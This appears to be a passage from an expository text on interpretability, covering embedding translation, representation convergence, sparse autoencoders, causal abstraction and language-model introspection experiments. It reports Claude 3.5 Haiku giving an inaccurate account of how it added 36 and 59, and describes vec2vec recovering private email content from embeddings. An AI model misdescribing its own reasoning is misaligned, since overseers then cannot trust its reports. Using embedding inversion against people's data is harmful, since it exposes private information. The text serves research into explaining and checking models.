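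Vec2vec maps both kinds of embedding into a shared space and from there into either model's own space. Its training rewards translations that a second network can't distinguish from real embeddings of the target model. With that reward alone, a translator could give every text the wrong embedding, as long as the translated embeddings as a whole resembled the target model's. The training therefore also requires that an embedding translated there and back returns to its starting point, and that translation preserves the similarities between embeddings. For one pair of models, leaving out either requirement reduced the share of correct matches from 91 per cent to zero.

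Jha and colleagues translated 8,192 embeddings at a time and counted a match when the nearest real embedding in the target space came from the same text. Translations between five text-only models matched in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. Gromov-Wasserstein transport, the method that aligned people's colour spaces without labels, found almost no correct matches between models built on different underlying networks, even though it was given the candidates. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same purpose.

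The translations are good enough to reveal private information. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of 50 company emails and used an existing program to reconstruct text from them. For the best pair of models, another language model classified 80 per cent of the reconstructions as revealing some information about the original email. An outsider can thus recover some of an embedding's content without access to the model that produced it.

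This outsider is in a similar position to Lässig's. They need a second model that they can query with texts they understand, and to know that the hidden documents are English texts, for example. They also need many embeddings. With 50,000 from one of the models, vec2vec matched 81 per cent correctly, but with 10,000 it matched only 1 per cent. A single embedding would not be enough to learn the translation, whereas a perception seems definite on its own. Vec2vec was also less reliable on unfamiliar material. Its accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 per cent on medical records, depending on the models, and from 0 to 72 per cent for translations to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

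### Do models converge on the same representations?

Jha and colleagues see their results as support for a strong version of the Platonic representation hypothesis. In the original version, Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. If so, any capable model we understand could serve as a reference for interpreting the others.

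Huh and colleagues relied mainly on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly. They counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both sets of neighbours. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

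Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with more images. For one pair of models, the overlap was 0.135 with the original 1,024 images, so an image and its caption shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. With 15 million images, the overlap fell to 0.008. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbours may be the few other vehicles, but in a large one a vision model can pick out cars in the same pose while a language model picks captions that mention the same make. Overlap stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that the benefit of stronger language models levels off for recent ones.

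Two models of the same kind kept their overlap as the collection grew, so these findings are compatible with vec2vec's success on text. But they limit what an outsider could learn about a language model from a vision model. The outsider might tell that a state is about a car, but not which car or which way it is facing. Koepke and colleagues also cite 2025 research in which networks behaved alike although their representations did not match, much like Lässig's standard networks.

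Researchers also disagree about how to measure convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can look more similar by chance. Wider layers raise some similarity scores, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. They estimated the effect of chance by shuffling which caption went with which image. After they corrected for this effect, the correlation between a language model's ability and a common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation with a measure of shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They propose that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances.

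In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that convergence extends beyond small neighbourhoods. They connected all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links. More capable models agreed more on which inputs were linked, though much less on how long the links were. When Shi and colleagues repeated this measurement, about 88 per cent of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the links add little to the evidence from neighbours. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove or reverse a trend in overall similarity because it first searches for the best pair of layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction in all four families of language models, so they regard convergence of the overall geometry as an open question.

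*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that, without an account of what fixes content, the hypothesis may lead us to mistake a spurious correlation for a representation. Suppose nearly every photograph and caption of a cow also includes grass. A vision model and a language model could then agree closely on how cows relate to other things, but we could not tell from their agreement whether either model's state is about cows or about cows on grass.

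## A small network with many correct explanations

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, requires more than agreement between models. A mechanistic explanation specifies an algorithm and the part of the network that carries out each step, so it could show whether a model's later layers respond to the cow, the grass or both. It would settle what the model's states are about only if the evidence supported just one explanation. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) extend the term to explanations, calling one identifiable if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests.

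They looked for competing explanations of networks that compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. These networks are small enough for a computer to search them exhaustively for explanations.

### Two readings of the same hidden units

An even smaller network shows how rival explanations arise. It has two hidden units, one that adds the inputs and another that squares their sum. To produce the output, the network doubles the first unit's activation and subtracts the second's.

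| Inputs | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Suppose we want to explain the network in terms of logic gates. Each hidden unit has three possible values, so we must decide which of them count as 1. If we count everything above 0.5, the first unit computes "or". If we count only values above 1.5, it computes "and". The second unit likewise computes "or" with a threshold of 0.5 and "and" with a threshold of 2. This allows two explanations:

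1. The first unit computes "or" and the second computes "and". The output is 1 when the first is 1 and the second is 0.
2. The first unit computes "and" and the second computes "or". The output is 1 when the second is 1 and the first is 0.

Both explanations fit all four inputs, although they assign the two steps to opposite units.

We can decide between the two explanations with an interchange intervention, which inserts a unit's activation from one input while the network processes another. For example, the first unit's activation is 2 when both inputs are 1. If we insert this 2 while the inputs are 1 and 0, the output becomes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, which counts as 1 with a threshold of 0.5. Under explanation 1, the insertion leaves "or" at 1, so the output should be 1. Under explanation 2, it changes "and" from 0 to 1, so the output should be 0. There are 16 ways to pair the input being processed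 with the input that supplies the activation. Explanation 1 predicts the output in all 16 cases and explanation 2 in only 6, so their interchange intervention accuracies are 1 and 0.375.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each and searched it in two ways. They first ran every subnetwork, or circuit, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed "exclusive or" perfectly. For each of these, they listed every way of assigning logic gates to its units so that the gates agreed with the activations from layer to layer. They found 45,543 assignments, an average of about 536 per circuit, not counting those that only swap the labels 0 and 1.

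The other search started from two algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched their intermediate steps under interchange interventions. It found 159 placements of these steps with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Interventions ruled out explanation 2 in the two-unit example, but here they did not narrow the explanations to one.

The 45,543 assignments include some that differ very little. Méloux and colleagues list 24 assignments for one circuit in another "exclusive or" network. In half of them, one hidden unit computes "not both" and another computes "neither", while in the other half the two units swap gates. As in the example, the difference comes from where the thresholds fall. But some assignments differ only in the last gate, and two of these last gates disagree only when both of their inputs are 0, which never happens when the network runs normally.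 An experimenter could force both inputs to 0 and perhaps rule out one of the gates, which fits Chalmers's view that a computation includes what the system would do in states it never reaches.

The circuit search found a median of 38 explanations in networks with two units in each hidden layer and 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which suggests that more demanding tasks allow fewer explanations. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different but think someone would have to show why.

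### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, so researchers often start by looking for features they can use to build one. Single units often mix several features. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has units if each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at a time.

For example, suppose a layer with two units represents cats by the direction (1, 0), snow by (0, 1) and pianos by (−1, −1). The activation (2, 0) then means cats with a strength of 2, and (−3, −3) means pianos with a strength of 3. The scheme fails if all three features have a strength of 1, because they add up to (0, 0), which is also the activation when none of them is present. It works well only if such combinations are rare.

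A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions from a model's activations:

1. The encoder multiplies an activation *x* by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives a list *z* that is often dozens of times longer than *x*. Each entry in the list is called a latent.
2. The decoder has a direction *d* for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the strength of its latent and adds the results, along with a constant, to produce a reconstruction *x̂*.
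3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over millions of activations:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + …).

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents and is weighted by λ. The directions must have length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using weaker latents and longer directions. Some newer types, such as TopK, keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents instead. After training, researchers name a latent based on the texts that activate it.

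The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with little activity, so the autoencoder may not learn the features that the model uses. If blue is (1, 0) and square is (0, 1), a blue square is (1, 1). Separate latents for blue and square would each have a strength of 1, giving a penalty of 2λ. A single latent in the direction (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the blue square with a strength of 1.41, giving a penalty of only 1.41λ. If the autoencoder has enough latents, the loss therefore favours learning "blue square", even if the model represents colour and shape separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate features that always occur together.

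### Do autoencoders find the same features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger autoencoders approach a complete list of basic features. They compared autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When they moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller one had missed something. Others overlapped with latents it already had. Some latents in the smaller autoencoder had split into several more specific ones in the larger one, and some in the larger one resembled combinations of latents in the smaller one.

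Leask and colleagues then trained another autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The new autoencoder broke down a latent for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that training larger autoencoders is unlikely to produce one set of basic units, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

Even at a fixed size, the features an autoencoder finds depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160m, using the same text in the same order. They paired the latents of the two autoencoders to maximise similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent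 of the latents were shared. For the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

Not all of the unshared latents were noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with more latents. It was higher for autoencoders trained with the penalty described above than for the TopK type. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders had found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose regard the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of what the model actually uses.

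The model may still have a definite set of features despite this disagreement, because an autoencoder's training can settle on many different solutions, and all of them may be imperfect attempts at the same answer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose features were known. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 directions, which were the features. When some directions were much rarer than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the 3,200, even though their reconstructions explained 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while the other three types still found almost none. The features were definite in every case, but whether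 an outsider could recover them depended on the type of autoencoder and on how often each feature occurred.

The usual scores may not reveal such failures. On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder weights were random or stayed close to random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. When researchers used the latents to edit the model, these versions scored 0.73 and ordinary ones 0.72. One version weakens the comparison slightly, because its directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points.

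### Features of the text and features of the computation

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so it makes a good control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with randomised weights. A language model wrote an explanation of what activated each latent. It was then given passages with some words marked and used the explanation to judge whether the latent had activated on those words.

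For the largest model, the explanations worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained original. The explanations did little better than chance in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. Training made more difference in smaller models.

Much of this may come from the words themselves. Suppose a random layer turns the activation (*a*, *b*) into (2*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*). The directions for cats, snow and pianos in the earlier example then become (2, 1), (1, −1) and (−3, 0), and an autoencoder could still find all three. In general, if *x* = *Dz*, where *D* contains the feature directions and *z* their strengths, then multiplying by any table of weights *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which has the same strengths in new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that the nonlinear steps in a random network can make its activations look sparser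 than its inputs.

A latent for pianos can therefore be a feature of the activations, with a sensible name and a high interpretability score, even if the model doesn't compute with it. In Harding's terms, the activation carries information about pianos, but the network may not use it.

Heap and colleagues did find differences between trained and random models. In the random copies, a typical latent responded to only one or a few particular words at every depth. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. They also cite a study of chess-playing models, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that chess concepts such as a knight fork are less closely tied to particular inputs than word meanings are.

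### A map that fits any algorithm

The main requirement of causal abstraction is that the network uses what the explanation describes. It treats an algorithm as an explanation of a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a foundation for interpretability that avoids "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

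A step of the algorithm may be spread over many units, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that gives the activation new coordinates. They assign some of the coordinates to each step, swap the values of those coordinates between two inputs and apply the map in reverse. The network then continues from the edited activation, and they check whether its output matches the algorithm's prediction. In the standard method, the map is essentially a rotation, and a computer searches for the best one.

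Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes empty if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Some activation in each layer can produce any given output.
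- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
- The network gives correct answers for the task.

The map can succeed because each activation still identifies its input. It can in effect recover the input, calculate the algorithm's intermediate steps and store them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map can return an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. The map does most of the computing, much as the observer does for Putnam's rock.

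Sutter and colleagues also tested this on Pythia models, using sentences in which two people, such as Juana and Kristi, find something and Kristi then gives it to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time or in reverse. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with models that had random weights and could not do the task. The proof assumes that the network gives correct answers, so the experiment extends the problem to models the proof doesn't cover.

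Restricting the map to linear functions blocks the proof. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own. A rotation can't compute the algorithm's steps by itself, so if it succeeds, the network must have done most of the computation. But the restriction assumes that the model stores its information linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are not stored this way. Anyone who allows nonlinear maps to find those concepts risks finding whatever they look for, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. Linear maps can also mislead, as they sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did.

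The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from their training data. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest that analyses should also test whether a map generalises. Their theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data, so it is weaker evidence against a simple map that keeps working on unfamiliar inputs.

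### Does an explanation have to be unique?

A defender of mechanistic interpretability can point out that interventions rule out many explanations that fit only the normal activations. In the two-unit network, they ruled out the explanation that put "and" in the first unit. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly finds that causal methods produce falsifiable claims more often than pictures of which words a model attends to, though many current interpretations still fall short.

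An intervention depends on choices, such as what to replace an activation with and how to score the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven such choices and concluded that the evidence for circuits does not hold under reasonable changes in the analysis. An edit can also put the model in a state it would not normally enter. The edited direction may then change the output even though the model's normal behaviour depends on a different direction. *Position* (2026) uses this example to argue that papers making causal claims should list their assumptions, test at least one and explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

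Some explanations can all be true because they describe the same network at different levels. For example, "it computes exclusive or" and "it computes 'or' but not 'and'" are both correct for the two-unit network. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude harmless cases like this by comparing only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. Even so, the activations are more definite than the choice of gates suggests. The first hidden unit holds the number of inputs that are 1, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Both "or" and "and" discard part of that information, so the two readings may conflict only because we describe three values with two.

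Researchers also need a way to tell when two explanations are really the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if all the networks that could implement them are equivalent. They use the similarity of two models' representations to estimate whether the models share an interpretation, without first describing that interpretation. A standard like this might considerably shorten a list of 45,543 explanations, but researchers would still have to choose between two explanations that place "or" in different units if those units have different effects.

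*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests first asking whether different methods find equivalent features, which is easier to answer than whether a method has found the true ones. Agreement would be encouraging, though methods can share a bias, such as a preference for linear directions.

Others reply that an explanation only has to be useful. If it lets engineers predict and control a model, they may not care whether a rival explanation would do the same. Méloux and colleagues mention a possible precedent in physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Usefulness is a reasonable standard for engineering, but adopting it means giving up the claim that the explanation identifies what the model's states are about. An explanation's usefulness can also depend on finding its rivals.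 According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, it is hard to tell whether a known mechanism produces a behaviour by itself or together with others. If engineers disable the mechanism they know about, the model may still behave as before.

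## A language model that explains its arithmetic wrongly

Researchers can also ask a language model how it reached an answer. An accurate reply would help them choose among explanations that fit the same evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95. When asked how, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The activations pointed to a different method, in which one part of the network approximates the sum while another works out its last digit.

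### Two paths to 95

On the path for size, a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activates another for "a sum near 92". On the other path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The feature for the pair of digits works like an entry in a memorised addition table. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, explains why the network needs such a step. Suppose a single unit had to respond whenever two numbers add up to 5. Its input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both totals contain the same four contributions. If the unit responds to the first two sums,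 their inputs are positive, so at least one of the other two inputs must be positive, and the unit also responds to a sum of 4 or 6.

The same feature is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959, it helps the model predict the year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the original feature stands for adding 6 and 9, not just for something specific to the prompt "36+59".

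### How an attribution graph traces the paths

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features affect each other and the output on one prompt. Researchers make one as follows:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks. Each of its features takes input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the blocks' outputs at that layer and every later one. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features.
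2. They run the model on the prompt and substitute the features for the feed-forward blocks. They hold the attention patterns and the normalisation at their original values, and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce a block's output.
3. They calculate the effect of each feature on each later one, which is now just its activation times a weight.
4. They remove the least influential features, then group and label the rest by hand.

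The error terms make the substitute's output match the model's on that prompt, however poor the substitute's features are. The graph is therefore only a hypothesis about the model, and Ameisen and colleagues tested it by editing the model's activations. When they reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", the model output 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. The features for rough size hardly changed. Reversing some of the size features disrupted that path but not the path for the last digit.

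Reversing the "ends in 9" feature gave 91, although 6 and 6 should give a number that ends in 2. So the edits are stronger evidence for two separate paths than for the exact role of each feature. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention fixed during their edits and typically reported the range of layers where an edit had the largest effect.

The graphs leave out much of the computation. The transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, and nobody can interpret the error terms that fill the gap. In an example from a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt. The graphs also don't explain attention. When Haiku correctly chose option B in a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model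 identified that option. The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Some part of Haiku may therefore carry the 1. But its explanation leaves out the estimate of the sum's size, and the edits show that this estimate affects the answer.

### Where the explanation came from

Haiku's explanation is partly right, since the network does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit, but the rest describes carrying as it is taught in school. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through different processes. Training adjusted its weights to produce correct sums by whatever method worked. Its explanations imitate those in the training text, where people describe carrying far more often than they describe estimating and looking up digits in parallel. A model can therefore give an orderly account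 of a calculation based on text about similar calculations, without using any information from the calculation itself.

This origin is an inference, because the graph traces the answer and not the words about carrying. Lindsey and colleagues did check that the model used the same two paths when it gave the answer in that conversation. "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous, since a teacher who asks it may want a method that justifies the answer. The model's failure to report the two paths doesn't show that it couldn't access that information. A transformer's attention can retrieve information from activations at earlier words, so a different question or further training might have produced a better report.

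### People who explain their choices wrongly

Psychologists have found similar mistakes in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it.

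In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, the share of related answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. To explain their answers, the students rarely mentioned the word pairs and instead said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

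Nisbett and Wilson also compared participants' reports with the guesses of people who knew only what the experiment involved. The guesses were very similar to the reports, including in their mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants had often relied on common beliefs about why people do things, which outsiders share. Haiku's explanation seems to have a similar source.

Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) went further and changed the outcome of the choice. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at once on only 13 per cent of these trials. When they didn't notice, their reasons were about as detailed and confident as those for their real choices.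 One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. This effect is called choice blindness.

The man was right that the woman in the photograph he was holding wore earrings. He was wrong about what led to his choice, and he could have made that mistake while seeing the photograph clearly. Haiku likewise gave the correct answer, 95, but described incorrectly how it got there. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people usually know what they are feeling or attending to at the moment, even if they don't know why. Their evidence therefore gives little reason to doubt someone who says that a cup looks red. To show that a system misdescribes its present content, an experimenter would need independent evidence of that content. Researchers have tried to get such evidence by injecting concepts into a model's activations.

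The distinction is less clear for the steps of a process. While Haiku is adding, "near 92" is the content of one of its activations, but Haiku's explanation leaves it out. Whether this omission is an error about content depends on whether that activation was ever available for report. People also have many states they can't report, such as the visual cortex's comparison of signals from the two eyes to judge depth.

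### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

An accurate self-report doesn't have to come from introspection either, because an outsider might have given the same one. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour, such as whether its answer to a prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. In experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. Its predictions stayed accurate even after the researchers changed its behaviour.

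The advantage appeared only on simple tasks. A commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* says that, before this training, GPT-3.5 predicted its own behaviour less accurately than a Llama model did.

A model could also succeed by working out its answer internally and then reporting one property of it. This would be like finding out whether you would laugh at a joke by imagining someone telling it. The model has an advantage over an outsider who cannot run it, but it needs no information about how it produces its answers. Another commenter in the same discussion asks whether linear regression would count as introspective because it fits its own predictions better than a different kind of model does. Two copies of a model tend to generalise from examples in the same way, so a copy may predict the original well without examining any internal state.

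Song and colleagues allowed for such similarity in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 open models about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences and words. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a very similar model's probabilities. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, note that some of these models were fairly small.

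Song and colleagues also tested whether models can judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, models judged their own temperature no better than other models' temperature. The setting takes effect only after the last layer has scored the possible words, so a model can learn about it only from the words already chosen, which an outsider can read too. The result is a good objection to treating a correct guess about temperature as introspection, but it is weaker evidence about whether models have access to their activations.

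### Training models to report on themselves

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models new preferences and then asked about them. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two options of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators, with five attributes. They drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character prefers the option with the higher score

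Σ *wᵢoᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of attribute *i* and *oᵢ* is the option's value on it. If ceiling height has a weight of 80 and floor area −40, for example, a flat with values of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 40 − 8 = 32.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. They used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on new characters whose preferences they had not been taught. The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

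| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, reporting on the taught preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody taught, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody taught, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found for people was about 0.80. This suggests that people can sometimes report their reasons much better than the shoppers did.

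The models couldn't have guessed the random weights from common sense or inferred them from choices earlier in the conversation. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, since learning the preferences may also have created a tendency to describe them correctly. The experiment also doesn't show privileged access, because an outsider can work out the weights from the choices, as the researchers did.

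In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked about internal processes more directly and included a comparison with outsiders. In one task, a trained explainer had to predict how Qwen3-8B's output would change after researchers replaced one of the model's activations with one from another prompt. In another, Qwen3-8B answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict the effect of removing the hint.

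| Explainer | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 8.9% |

These figures are the shares of predictions that were exactly right. Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a changed answer for only 8.6 per cent of the questions with hints, although about half of the answers did change. Having the right weights was not enough for it to report their effects.

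Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the two trained explainers as privileged access. In the first task, though, both explainers received the inserted activation, so the copy's advantage was in interpreting it. A further experiment suggests that this advantage comes from having similar activations. Explainers described which texts activate a feature of Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge scored their descriptions. A copy of that model scored 76.2, but the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after preliminary training to align its activations with those of the smaller model. Another model can therefore do as well as the model itself if its activations are similar enough, so "privileged" is a misleading word for the advantage.

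Later studies disagree about whether even this advantage is general. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. The training helped, but each model judged the other as well as the other judged itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from models of other families, even stronger ones. Some models may have gained from seeing their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first.

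In the first study, the outsiders had trained on many examples of the other model's behaviour, while in the second they had only the inputs and outputs they were asked to explain. A model's own explanation may reveal habits that an outsider could also learn from enough examples. If so, both results could be right without the model having any information that outsiders could never learn.

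## Concepts injected into a language model's activations

A language model may answer "bread" when asked what it is thinking about. Like Haiku's account of carrying the 1, that answer could come from similar text in its training data and not from its activations. Further questions only produce more text of the same kind, so conversation alone cannot distinguish introspection from confabulation. To do that, an experimenter needs to know what the model's state was about independently of its answers.

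Concept injection is meant to provide that knowledge. The experimenter adds a pattern representing a known concept to the model's activations, leaves the text unchanged, and compares the model's report with the concept. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that experimenters cannot directly set a particular internal state in a person and have to change the stimulus instead. In the choice blindness experiment, for example, they swapped the photographs.

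### Putting bread into the residual stream

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used concept injection on nine Claude models. Anthropic, which develops Claude, first published the work in October 2025. To make a vector for bread, Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for prompts about other words. For example, if the activation for bread is (4, 1) and the average is (3, 2), the concept vector is (1, −1). Adding it at the same layer with a strength of 2 changes an activation of (5, 5) to (7, 3), which the later layers then process.

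The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and lasted through the reply. Another Claude model judged the replies. A successful reply had to be coherent, say that the model detected a thought, and name the right concept. The claim of detection also had to come before the first mention of the concept, because a model that has already written "bread" can read the word in its own reply, as an outsider can.

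At the best injection strength and layer (about two thirds of the way through the model), Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials with 50 randomly chosen words. Most other settings gave lower success rates. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3 per cent. Some variants trained to avoid refusals gave many false positives.

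In many failures, the model denied detecting an injected thought. After an injection of "ocean", it once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had influenced the model's words, but the model didn't report it. Stronger injections made the model talk about the concept as if it were present, or produce garbled text. Even successful replies contain claims that nobody can check. When Opus 4.1 called an injected thought "overly intense", it may just have been elaborating on the prompt.

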